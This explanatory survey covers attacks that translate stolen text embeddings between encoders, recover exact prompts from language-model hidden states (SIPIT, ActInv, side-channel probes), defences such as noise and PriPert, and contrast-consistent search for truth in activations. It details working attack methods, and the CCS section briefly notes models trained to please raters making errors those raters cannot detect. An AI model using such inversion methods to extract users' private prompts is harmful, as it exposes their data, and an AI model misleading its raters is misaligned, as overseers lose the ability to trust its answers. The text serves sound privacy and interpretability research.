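For the main tests, Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They used five encoders, which gave 20 combinations of source and target. In each combination, the two encoders embedded sets of a million 64-token passages, with no passages in common. Three of the encoders (GTE, E5 and Stella) share the BERT architecture. The table separates combinations of these three from the rest, and its last column gives the accuracy when the attacker compares the vectors without translating them.

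| Texts | Candidates | Unrelated encoders (14 combinations) | BERT encoders (6 combinations) | BERT encoders, no translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8,192 | 82–100% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% | 91–100% | 89–100% |
| Hospital records | 8,192 | 1–60% | 46–100% | 59–100% |

The BERT encoders are a weak test of vec2vec because their vectors are already compatible. On hospital records, translation often lowered accuracy. Translating from GTE to E5, for example, reduced it from 98% to 54%. Unrelated encoders are the important test because comparing their vectors directly is no better than guessing. On new passages from Natural Questions, vec2vec found the right text among 8,192 at least 82% of the time, even though it was trained without matching pairs.

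Accuracy on hospital records was much lower. It was above 50% for three of the 14 unrelated combinations and at most 27% for the other eleven. Even the worst result, 1%, is about 80 times better than chance, so the translation partly works on text unlike the training data. Accuracy was higher on tweets, but there were only 800 of them to choose from.

Jha and colleagues also report the average cosine similarity between each translation and its correct target, which was 0.74 to 0.92 on Natural Questions. A high average does not always mean that translations are closest to the right targets. For translation from GTR to E5, vec2vec and optimal transport, a standard family of matching algorithms, both scored 0.83. Yet vec2vec ranked the right text first 84% of the time and optimal transport essentially never did, even though optimal transport had vectors of the same texts from both encoders.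 This can happen if an encoder's vectors all point in broadly similar directions, because their average will then be fairly close to every target.

The method nearly failed for some pairs that included CLIP, an encoder trained partly on images. Translation from CLIP to the Granite encoder was 72% accurate, but between CLIP and either GTE or E5, accuracy was at most 1% in both directions. A difference in size between encoders was less of an obstacle. vec2vec reached about 90% accuracy among 1,024 candidates when translating between GTE and a Qwen encoder with 37 times as many parameters, although training took 20 days on one GPU.

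Accuracy depends heavily on the size of the stolen database. Jha and colleagues used a million GTR vectors in every test, since an attacker could produce these freely, and varied the number of GTE vectors, which represented the stolen database. Accuracy was 1% with 10,000 GTE vectors, 81% with 50,000 and 92% with 500,000.

### From translated vectors to facts

A real thief has no list of candidate texts to match against the embeddings, so Jha and colleagues also tried to extract information from the translations in two ways.

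In the simpler test, the researchers used the known encoder to embed descriptions of 2,673 diseases and other medical concepts. They picked the ten closest to each translated hospital record and counted a success if at least one applied to the patient. For unrelated encoders, this succeeded for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation. The correct vectors would have succeeded for 76% to 100%. The translations therefore reveal something about patients, including conditions that never appeared in the training data, but lose most of the medical detail that the original vectors would have revealed.

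They also tried to recover text from the translated embeddings of 50 Enron emails, using the attack from *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*. GPT-4o judged that up to 80% of the results leaked information about the original email, depending on the encoders. The 80% is for the best of 20 encoder pairs, and with only 50 emails, the true rate for that pair could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Direct queries to the encoder gave 82% to 92% in the earlier Enron test, but both tests used the same weak criterion, so the small difference doesn't show that translation loses little information. One email to a man called John listed trades for a particular date, and its reconstruction mentioned future transactions and a "John G".

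The exact wording of a text probably can't be recovered from a vec2vec translation of its embedding. In the noise tests on Vec2Text, recovery mostly failed once the cosine similarity between the stored vector and the correct text's embedding fell to 0.96. After translation by vec2vec, the similarity is below 0.96 for every pair of encoders.

### What the attacker already knows

Like most methods called input-free, vec2vec needs inputs. The attacker must know the language of the hidden documents and supply a large number of other texts.

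In the experiments, the attacker also had texts similar to those in the stolen database. The million "stolen" vectors and the million known ones came from different passages of the same collection, so both clouds contained the same topics in the same proportions, which matching their shapes relies on. An attacker who stole the database of a hospital or law firm would have to guess what it contained and collect similar texts. If a topic made up a third of the database but a hundredth of the attacker's collection, the two clouds would have different shapes even if both encoders arranged the same texts identically.

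vec2vec had already learned the translation from Natural Questions before it was tested on tweets and hospital records, so those tests don't address this problem. In effect, the attacker also had a million vectors of ordinary encyclopedia text from the unknown encoder. An attacker who stole only the vectors of the hospital records would have to learn the translation from those.

Because training is unstable, Jha and colleagues trained from several starting points and kept the best result, using the correct vectors to measure accuracy. An attacker wouldn't have those vectors and would have to choose by some other sign, such as low losses. But a wrong translation can have low losses too, as the rectangle example shows.

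### Linear maps and later replications

Dar replaced the adversarial training with a much simpler procedure, mini-vec2vec. It assumes that, after subtracting the average vector from each encoder's space, one space is approximately a rotated or mirrored copy of the other. The attacker groups each set of vectors into 20 clusters and looks for the pairing of clusters that best preserves the similarities between their centres. This is the four-point puzzle with 20 points, except that the centres match only roughly. A single attempt often goes wrong, so the attacker repeats the clustering and pairing 30 times and combines the results.

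The paired clusters then serve as landmarks. The attacker describes every vector by its similarity to each landmark, which makes vectors from the two encoders comparable. The attacker then matches each stolen vector with the average of the 50 known vectors whose descriptions are most similar, computes the best matrix W from these approximate pairs, applies it to the stolen vectors, finds closer matches, and repeats.

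Dar tested the same five encoders on 60,000 texts from Natural Questions, using about 26,000 of them per encoder for training. The procedure ranked the right text first among 8,192 in 96% to 100% of cases. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a GPU for vec2vec. The procedure often settled on a worse solution between GTR and GTE until Dar raised the number of clusters to 30. An attacker without correct pairs might not notice the worse solution, but its accuracy was still around 90%.

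This result weakens the idea that keeping an encoder secret protects the vectors. It also weakens the case for storing their numbers in a secret order, because the matrix W can undo the reordering along with the rotation. Both measures could still help an organisation whose database is small or has unusual contents, since Dar also drew both training sets from a single collection.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues reran both methods on Natural Questions in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (October 2026), with the same five encoders and 250,000 passages for each side. They measured the share of candidates that lie closer to a translated embedding than the correct match does, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. mini-vec2vec scored 0.0003, their own variant of mini-vec2vec scored 0.0000, and vec2vec scored 0.41, barely better than chance. By contrast, the worst average rank that Jha and colleagues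 reported for vec2vec with these encoders on Natural Questions corresponds to about 0.0005.

The large gap is more likely due to Schnaus and colleagues averaging over five random starting points instead of keeping the best one. Their smaller training sets probably don't explain it, since vec2vec had done well with only 50,000 stolen vectors. Their replication supports the claim that text encoders can be matched without pairs, but it also shows that vec2vec is an unreliable way to do it.

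They also matched image encoders with text encoders, using photographs and captions. Their method scored 0.15 on average, while vec2vec was generally close to chance. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million matching images and captions, scores 0.0006. A score of 0.15 is enough to find the right sort of scene but not the right caption. When the captions came from a different dataset than the photographs, the score worsened to 0.24. This is the closest available test of an attacker who has only a rough guess of what a database contains, and it suggests that such a guess can be enough for coarse matching. It is still unknown how much a poor guess would hurt matching between text encoders, which is far more precise.

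### How much the encoders really share

The success of these methods doesn't settle whether the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is true. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that much of the evidence for it is a statistical artefact. Common measures of similarity between networks give higher scores to networks with longer vectors or more layers, even when the networks are unrelated. To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that the two networks' vectors no longer matched, and counted only similarity above the level that the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence between image and language models then disappeared in measures that compare the overall shape of the two sets of vectors. Items still had similar close neighbours in both kinds of model, but the distances between them didn't match.

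*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison changed two things at once. The local measure depended only on which items are related, while the global ones also depended on numerical distances or similarities. The paper adds a global measure that depends only on which items are linked in the shortest network connecting them all. Larger models agreed more on these links too, but the trend faded as the measure required closer agreement on distances. On both accounts, exact distances converge least. This is a problem for an attacker, because vec2vec and mini-vec2vec use distances and similarities. It fits the coarse results for images and captions, but the text encoders in Dar's tests evidently agree on similarities well enough for a rotation to match their embeddings.

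Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that separately trained systems share structure but doubt that it reflects a fundamental level of reality. The shared structure might instead come from the methods used to make embeddings, the way human brains process information, or the conditions on Earth under which people produced all the data. The explanation doesn't matter to a thief if the encoder is an ordinary one. But if the structure comes mainly from similar training methods, an encoder built in an unusual way could be much harder to match than the five in these tests.

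The attacker may not be able to tell in advance how well translation will work. Schnaus and colleagues found that a standard measure of similarity between two spaces explains 69% of the variation in how well their method works across pairs of data types, most of them scientific. But computing that measure requires vectors of the same items from both encoders, which the attacker lacks, and the researchers know of no reliable substitute that avoids this requirement.

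## Recovering exact prompts from a language model's hidden states

A language model's hidden states give an attacker much more information than an embedding does, since the model produces a vector for every token in every layer. In split inference, the server receives all the vectors from one layer, and it often has the model's weights too. With the weights, it can compute the hidden states of any prompt it guesses, without buying queries or collecting leaked pairs of texts and vectors.

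Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state. If they did, nobody could tell from that state which prompt the user had typed. The proof was needed because several parts of a language model appear to discard information: attention mixes many vectors into one, and normalisation rescales every vector to a similar size.

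### The injectivity theorem

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem concerns language models in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, such as GPT-2 and Llama. Suppose a developer picks the starting weights at random and trains the model for any finite number of steps. Then, with probability 1, any two different prompts s and s′ have different hidden states at their last tokens:

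s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s) ≠ r(s′)

Here r(s) is the final hidden state at the last position of the prompt s. A collision is a pair of different prompts s and s′ for which r(s) = r(s′).

To prove the theorem, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the weights, θ, as the variable. The squared distance between the two last states is then a function of the weights, and the prompts collide wherever it is zero:

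D(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|²

This function is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals a power series, which is like a polynomial with infinitely many terms. A language model consists of additions, multiplications, exponentials and a few other real-analytic operations, and combining them gives another real-analytic function. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, if a model had a single weight w and two prompts had the states w² and 3w − 2, they would collide only at w = 1 and w = 2, and a random weight from a continuous range has probability zero of being either. The argument fails for functions with corners. If the states were max(0, w) and max(0, 2w), the prompts would collide for every negative w.

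The last step is to show that D isn't zero everywhere, which requires only one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different last states. If the prompts end in different tokens, the weights can be set to switch off every layer, so that each last state is the vector of the last token plus a vector for its position. If the prompts differ only earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token into the last position. The weight settings that make any one pair of prompts collide therefore have zero volume. Since there are only finitely many prompts up to the model's maximum length, the settings that make at least one pair collide also have zero volume.

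Training could in principle undo this by moving many different starting weights onto the collision set. Each step of gradient descent, the basic training method, changes the weights as follows:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

L measures the model's errors, ∇L is the direction in which they grow fastest, and η is the step size. To reach the collision set with more than zero probability, a step would have to flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this can't happen because, outside a set of weights with no volume, a step only stretches or bends the space around each point.

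### Assumptions and collision tests

The theorem requires the activation functions, which a feed-forward layer applies to each number, to be real-analytic. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models and found that all of them meet this condition. The theorem also requires training by gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1, on either the full data or batches of it. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each step using earlier gradients, and the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. Someone who sets the weights by hand can also easily create collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

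A more basic gap is that the theorem treats weights as exact real numbers. A computer can store only finitely many different weights, and a finite set has no volume, so the theorem could hold even if every storable model were an exception. It would be a strange coincidence if collisions were common in stored models, but only tests can rule this out.

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and Python code, and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion pairs in several models. They found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 0.000001. The smallest distance in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

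They then searched where collisions seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts with the closest last states, added every possible next token to each, and compared the resulting states, about 343 billion pairs for the model Gemma 3 1B. Again they found no collisions. In another test, they put 10,000 different Wikipedia extracts before the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The model predicts "dog" in every case, so the extract barely affects the prediction, but the last states still differed clearly.

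These tests cover a tiny fraction of all prompts. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. The results indicate that an accidental collision between two ordinary prompts is very unlikely, but they can't rule out that someone could find one on purpose.

### How SIPIT recovers a prompt

SIPIT, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built to recover prompts, works through the tokens in order, since later tokens don't affect earlier states.

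Suppose an attacker has the hidden states h₁ and h₂ from some layer for an unknown two-token prompt, "The capital". Only the first token affects h₁, so the attacker runs the model on one-token prompts such as "A", "Cat" and "The" until one reproduces h₁. The attacker then tries "The cat", "The house", "The capital" and so on until the state at the second position matches h₂. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this takes at most 2 × 50,257 = 100,514 checks, although there are about 2.5 billion two-token prompts. For 20 tokens, the worst case is about a million checks, compared with the 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

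SIPIT can skip most of these checks. It inserts an adjustable vector in place of the unknown token and computes how to change that vector so that the resulting state moves closer to the stolen one. It then first tries the tokens whose vectors are nearest to the adjusted vector. This changes only the order of the guesses, so the worst case stays the same.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small. Most were meaningful sentences, and a tenth were random tokens. SIPIT recovered every token, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also recovered everything but took 65 minutes. An older method that adjusts a prompt by gradients, without checking candidates one at a time, recovered nothing. SIPIT took longer on larger models, needing about two minutes for ten-token prompts with Mistral 7B and nine with Llama 3.1 8B, again without errors.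 It tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position, or around 270 tokens for Llama.

### From injective to invertible

SIPIT needs the weights up to the layer that produced the states, and the state at every position in that layer, whereas the theorem is about the last state alone. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* therefore takes a large step when it infers invertibility from injectivity. Injectivity guarantees that only one prompt fits a given last state, but it doesn't provide a practical way to find that prompt. Similarly, nobody can recover an arbitrary input from its SHA-256 hash, even though no two inputs are known to share one.

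A prompt's last hidden state is probably easier to invert than a hash, because similar prompts tend to have similar states, so an attacker can use the distance between a guess's state and the target state to guide the search. Vec2Text does this with embeddings. But Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for the last state to future work, and there is no obvious way to adapt SIPIT, because without the earlier states an attacker can't confirm the first token before guessing the second.

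Exact recovery of a long prompt from one stored hidden state isn't always possible, even in principle. A hidden state of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. An arbitrary token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 16.97 bits (log₂ 128,000), so 3,863 arbitrary tokens take slightly more than 65,536 bits. There are therefore more prompts of that length than possible stored states, and some prompts must share a state. This doesn't contradict the injectivity theorem, which assumes exact real numbers.

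Nearly all of the prompts in this count are gibberish, and ordinary text needs far fewer bits per token. If each token of ordinary text takes about 4 bits, a state has room for roughly 16,000 tokens, though a model may not use the space that efficiently. SIPIT avoids this limit because each state has to identify only one more token.

Because of rounding and noise, the stolen state may not exactly match the one the attacker computes. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still works if the error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states at that position. If those states are 1 apart, any error below 0.5 leaves the true token as the best match. Rounding differences between machines are probably well within this margin in most cases.

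Quantization is a coarser kind of rounding that stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models quantized to 4 or 8 bits. They report that quantization more than doubled the smallest distance between states, though their figures for three models show increases of 1.5 to 5.2 times. The SIPIT tests on Mistral and Llama used 4-bit weights, so quantization alone doesn't protect a prompt. But an attacker who runs the same quantized model gets the same states, which makes the prompt much easier to recover than if the attacker used the original weights.

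Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that any system that stores or sends hidden states is in effect handling the user's text, and that the same data-protection duties should apply. Their results support this well when someone has the model's weights and a complete set of states from one layer. For a single last state, they show only that it usually contains enough information to identify the prompt.

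### Searching for the whole prompt at once

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) described attacks on hidden states before SIPIT appeared. Its strongest attacks need the same access as SIPIT but search for all the tokens together. The attacker starts with a blank input vector at each position and adjusts these vectors until the model produces hidden states close to the stolen ones. The attacker then replaces each vector with the token whose own vector is most similar.

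This works well for early layers, but in deeper layers the gradients that guide the search become enormous and lead it in the wrong direction. Dong and colleagues therefore developed a variant, Token Basis Selection, which builds each input vector from a fixed set of directions and limits how much of each it can use. They tested both methods on the 32-layer model Llama 2 7B, using 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens.

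| Layer | Method | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | direct search | 52.6% | 88 |
| 8 | Token Basis Selection | 48.2% | 83 |
| 16 | Token Basis Selection | 31.7% | 69 |
| 24 | Token Basis Selection | 27.4% | 75 |
| 32 | Token Basis Selection | 4.0% | 56 |

The decline probably occurs because the search gets harder in deep layers, not because those layers lose the prompt. In GPT-2, the time SIPIT needed rose only slightly from the first layer to the last. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model for programming, Token Basis Selection exactly recovered 64% of the longest prompts in one collection of coding problems. Dong and colleagues suspect that a difference in how that model computes attention makes its states easier to read, but they didn't test this.

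In their best-known result, they recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B with a token F1 of 86.88. The limit of 3,863 arbitrary tokens for one state doesn't apply here because the attacker had 4,112 states and the prompt was ordinary text. With the best settings, the average F1 for the 25 longest prompts in each of four medical and coding collections was between 92 and 98.

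The attack recovered none of those long prompts exactly. In one prompt about a family dispute, it returned "boyfriend" instead of "friend", which was the third-closest candidate, because the two words have similar vectors. Running the closest few candidates through the model and comparing the resulting states, as SIPIT does, would probably have corrected many such errors.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) adds a check of this kind. The attacker has the weights of GPT-2 Small and the last-layer state at every position. Like SIPIT, the attack recovers one token at a time, but it finishes adjusting the vector before it tries any real tokens. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token web prompts exactly when it made up to 1,000 adjustments and considered the 2,000 nearest tokens. With 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 tokens, it recovered 97.5%.

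Słowikowski and Majewski credit the wider choice of tokens for this improvement. Their other tests suggest that the extra adjustments mattered too, since the method already recovered about 84% with 2,000 adjustments and only 2,000 tokens. Because 10,000 tokens is a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, the most accurate version comes fairly close to trying every token. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered all of the prompts and took 0.65 seconds per token, while the more accurate version of the new method took about 31.

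The study's more useful finding is that an attacker can tell whether a recovered prompt is right without seeing the original. The computed state matched the stolen one almost perfectly until the attack chose a wrong token. The mismatch then jumped, and it grew at later positions because the attack was building on a mistake. By the end of the prompt, the total mismatch was about ten billion times as large for failed recoveries as for exact ones. Most errors involved common function words, and the attack recovered content words almost perfectly, so the mistakes would rarely hide what a user was asking about.

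### Attacks on split inference

In their study of split inference, Fan and Wang assume that the user's device runs the first five layers. They also assume that the server has the whole model's weights and follows the protocol, but tries to recover the prompt from the states it receives. Their attack, ActInv, adjusts the input vectors at all positions for 2,000 steps, using cosine similarity to compare the states they produce with the received ones. It then picks the token nearest to each vector.

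The tests of ActInv used general questions, averaging 36 tokens, and patients' messages to doctors, averaging 112. Across six Qwen3 models of different sizes, at least 99.7% of the tokens it returned were correct, and it found at least 98.4% of the original tokens. Results were slightly worse for the Falcon3 family, where it found 92% to 99% of the original tokens. On shortened prompts in Qwen3 8B, ActInv and SIPIT both scored over 99.6%, but ActInv took 47 seconds per prompt and SIPIT almost five minutes. ActInv is faster because it processes the whole prompt in each step instead of starting again for every token.

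ActInv's accuracy is an experimental result that the injectivity theorem doesn't guarantee. Fan and Wang argue that the theorem provides a strong foundation for ActInv because, if different prompts always have different states, then under ideal conditions a search that reduces the distance to zero must have found the right prompt. But the theorem covers only prompts made of real tokens, while ActInv searches among all possible input vectors. Nearly all of these correspond to no token, and some may produce the same states as the true prompt. Słowikowski and Majewski saw something close to this in GPT-2, where the search sometimes reached an almost perfect match with a vector whose nearest token was wrong. SIPIT has a firmer basis because it accepts only real tokens.

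### Attackers without the weights

Dong and colleagues also considered an attacker who can run texts through a model and see its hidden states but doesn't have its weights. An outside auditor might be in this position. The attacker collects texts paired with their hidden states and trains a second language model to translate the states back into text, much as GEIA does with embeddings.

When the test prompts resembled the training texts and averaged 26 tokens, this inverter recovered 61.4% of them exactly, more than the attacks that used the weights had recovered from the older Llama 2. On a different collection, with prompts averaging 177 tokens, it recovered none exactly, although its F1 was still 73. An inverter trained on general instructions also did much better on long prompts about mental health than on coding problems. As with embeddings, a decoder that learns from examples therefore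 depends on having examples similar to the prompts it must recover, while a search that uses the weights makes no assumptions about the topic.

The two approaches also make different errors. A search that uses the model's weights tends to leave fragments of foreign words or symbols that a reader can spot where it has gone wrong. The trained inverter produces clean text but may leave out whole sentences from the middle or end, so its output looks more reliable than it is. An attacker without the weights has to query the model again to check it.

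If the secret model is a modified version of a public one, the attacker could also try the public model's weights, but even moderate retraining disrupts the search considerably. Dong and colleagues trained a detector that could almost always identify a model's family from its hidden states. Recovering the prompts was much harder. For a medical version of Llama 3, the original Llama 3 weights gave an F1 of only 32 on mental health prompts. Training the original model to imitate the medical version's states raised this to 43, compared with more than 90 with the correct weights.

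An attacker may not need access to the software. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) placed a magnetic probe next to the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer, while it ran a Llama model with one billion parameters. They recorded the electromagnetic signal during the last step of each prediction, when the model uses its final hidden state to score every token. They then used a neural network to estimate the 2,048 numbers of the hidden state from the signal.

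To train that network, the attacker needs a similar device and many recordings from it. Alhalawani and colleagues collected about 2,400 recordings for each of 50 words related to health and privacy. When they used the estimated state to score all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, the correct token ranked first in 94.3% of new recordings of these words. For words that weren't in the training recordings, the best version never ranked the correct token in the top five, but ranked it in the top 100 in 67% of cases, which may be enough to reveal the topic.

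To recover the prompt, they then trained a decoder on about 2.7 million prompts and their hidden states, which they could compute because the model's weights are public. They applied the decoder to the estimated states, and its output contained the secret keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. For the prompt "Say the words 'hello coping' and nothing else, with no punctuation", it produced "Write 'hello coping' once, with no extra words."

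This is much weaker evidence of prompt recovery than the percentage suggests. Every test prompt had that form and differed only in the keyword, which was the word the model was about to produce. The next word has to be easy to read from a final hidden state, whatever else the state contains. The test is therefore little evidence of whether the method could recover a long private question from a single estimated state. The researchers also fixed the processor's speed and used a hardware signal to mark the start of each computation, while a real attacker would have to find the right moment in the recording. They suggest shielding the device or randomising the order of the calculations as defences.

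### Noise and other defences for hidden states

A user's device could distort its hidden states before sending them, but the server needs accurate states to give a good answer. Dong and colleagues tested four defences against their trained inverter, using the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and prompts about mental health. They measured how useful the model remained by its score on a multiple-choice exam where random guessing gets 25%.

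- Quantization to 4 or 8 bits hardly affected either the exam score or the attack.
- Dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers to zero, reduced the exam score to near guessing when it removed 70% of them. The recovered text still had a similarity of over 70 out of 100 to the original.
- Random noise in the input vectors lowered the exam score below 40% before it had much effect on the attack. Stronger noise stopped the attack but also reduced the model to guessing.
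- Noise that satisfied differential privacy had a similar problem. At a level that slightly reduced the exam score, the attack worked as well as before.

The similarity of just over 70 under dropout may mean that the attacker learned the general subject and little else. The score compares embeddings of the original text and its reconstruction, and texts on related subjects can score highly with few words in common. In another of Dong and colleagues' tests, reconstructions with an average similarity of 77 had a token F1 of only 28. The noise also affected their two types of attack very differently. Token Basis Selection, which uses the weights, recovered nothing meaningful even at the lowest level of differential-privacy noise they tried.

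ActInv was more resistant to noise. Fan and Wang added random noise to the states of two small models. At a noise level of 0.1, about 95% of the tokens that ActInv returned for general questions were still correct. At a level of 1, which made the server's answers useless, this share fell to 4% for Qwen3 0.6B but only to 79% for Falcon3 1B. In the larger Qwen3 8B, noise of 0.1 lowered the scores of both ActInv and SIPIT to about 91%. The same amount of noise can evidently protect prompts much better in one model than in another, so a developer would have to test each model separately.

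Setting the smallest numbers in each state to zero also offered limited protection. When half of each state's numbers were zeroed this way, 93% of the tokens that ActInv returned for Qwen3 0.6B were correct. Fan and Wang then designed a defence called PriPert, which estimates how changes to the state would alter a reconstruction of the input and zeroes the numbers chosen to make that reconstruction as inaccurate as possible. With half the numbers zeroed, only 37% of the returned tokens were correct. They report that the server's answers became only slightly worse.

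PriPert may be much weaker against an attacker who knows about it. Fan and Wang regard ActInv as such an attacker because cosine similarity should be insensitive to the zeros. This is only partly true, since the zeroed positions drop out of the dot product but still count towards the length of the state that the attacker computes. An attacker could instead ignore those positions and compare only the remaining numbers, which PriPert doesn't change. Each state of Qwen3 0.6B would still have about 500 of these, which should be more than enough to identify one token at a time, as SIPIT does.

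Dong and colleagues doubt that distorting the states can ever protect a prompt well, because the remaining layers need much of the same information that an attacker would use. Homomorphic encryption would let the server compute on encrypted states without reading them, but it is still far too slow for language models. For now, they recommend running the server's part of the model inside secure hardware that hides its memory from the server's operator.

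## Contrast-consistent search: looking for truth without labels

Even an exact copy of a prompt doesn't show whether the model treats a statement in it as true. Researchers usually test for this with a linear probe trained on statements labeled true or false. But people can only label statements according to their own beliefs, so the probe may learn to predict human opinion, including its mistakes. There are also no labels for questions that nobody can answer.

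Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method looks for truth in a model's activations without using labels. They worried that models trained to imitate people would repeat common misconceptions, and that models trained to please human raters might make errors the raters couldn't detect. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. They expected few other features of a model's activations to be consistent in this way.

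### From pairs of sentences to a probe

The researcher writes out a yes-no question twice, once with each answer, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one is right, and the researcher doesn't need to know which. The model processes both texts, and the researcher keeps the hidden state at the last token of each. For most of their datasets, Burns and colleagues trained on about 600 such pairs.

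The most obvious difference between the two states is that one comes from a text ending in "Yes" and the other from a text ending in "No". To remove this difference, the researcher normalizes the states by subtracting the average Yes state from each Yes state and the average No state from each No state. Ideally, the main difference left within each pair is which text is true.

A linear probe then converts each normalized state h into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true:

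p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each pair gives two such numbers, p⁺ for the Yes text and p⁻ for the No text. Training adjusts w and b to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could do this by always giving 0.5, so the second term, confidence, penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0.

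If the probe gives 0.9 to the Yes text and 0.2 to the No text, the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the second is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. We average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get the probe's answer, here 0.85, which means yes. Suppose a probe along another direction in the hidden states, one that has nothing to do with truth, gives 0.99 and 0.01. Its loss is only 0.0001, so minimizing the loss favors that direction over the first.

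The loss is also zero both for a perfect probe and for one that gives 0 to every true text and 1 to every false one. Burns and colleagues used labels to choose between the two readings: they scored both against the correct answers and reported the better one. They also described a way to avoid using labels in principle. If two statements land on opposite sides of the probe, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and the side where it lands is the false side. This requires running new texts through the model.

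### The results of 2022 and what produced them

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the datasets. For the other five, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction that made them choose the two answers equally often. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

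One test of CCS put absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The direct answers of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while CCS stayed above 82%. Most of the other models weren't misled, and correct answers before the question had a similar effect to absurd ones. The extra text may therefore have confused UnifiedQA, rather than led it to give answers that its activations represented as false.

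A simpler method that doesn't use the consistency rule did almost as well, reaching 70.1%. It subtracts the No state from the Yes state in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most, known as the top principal component.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, then tested the two parts of the loss separately on Llama 2 7B. On five datasets where CCS scored 87% to 100%, the confidence term alone scored 81% to 100%, and the consistency term 60% to 70%. They attribute this to hidden states barely varying along many directions. A probe along such a direction outputs about 0.5 for every input, which is consistent but meaningless. The confidence term favours directions with a lot of variation, and truth is often one of these because of how people construct the pairs.

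Schouten and Bloem replaced CCS's training with a direct calculation that measures consistency relative to variation. It was about as accurate as CCS and didn't depend on a random starting point, but it doesn't show what the direction means. They found that CCS was unreliable on datasets whose pairs didn't isolate a single difference.

CCS is no longer the most accurate label-free method. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. This method scored 77% on school maths problems, compared with 67% for CCS, and 90.9% on questions about common misconceptions, compared with 63%. But it needs the model's predictions for many labelled texts, so it can't be applied to stored activations.

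### Many features satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Suppose a probe answers yes to every question longer than ten words (p⁺ = 1, p⁻ = 0) and no to every other question (p⁺ = 0, p⁻ = 1). Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, which is the best possible result.

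Farquhar and colleagues also proved that any probe can be converted into a classifier for any other property without changing its loss. The conversion replaces each probability p with 1 − p wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one. For example, the pair 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term stays at 0.01. The original confidence term would change from 0.04 to 0.01 because it rewards only numbers near 0. They therefore used a corrected version that also rewards numbers near 1, which gives 0.01 in both cases.

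They acknowledge that the proofs show only that such probes exist. A linear probe might not be able to compute the property, or training might not find a probe that does. But if there are fewer training texts than numbers in a hidden state, a linear probe can usually fit almost any property that divides the training questions evenly. What the probe learns then depends mostly on which property stands out in the activations.

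Farquhar and colleagues tested this mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained each type of probe from 50 random starting points. In the first experiment, the pairs asked whether a film review was positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly.

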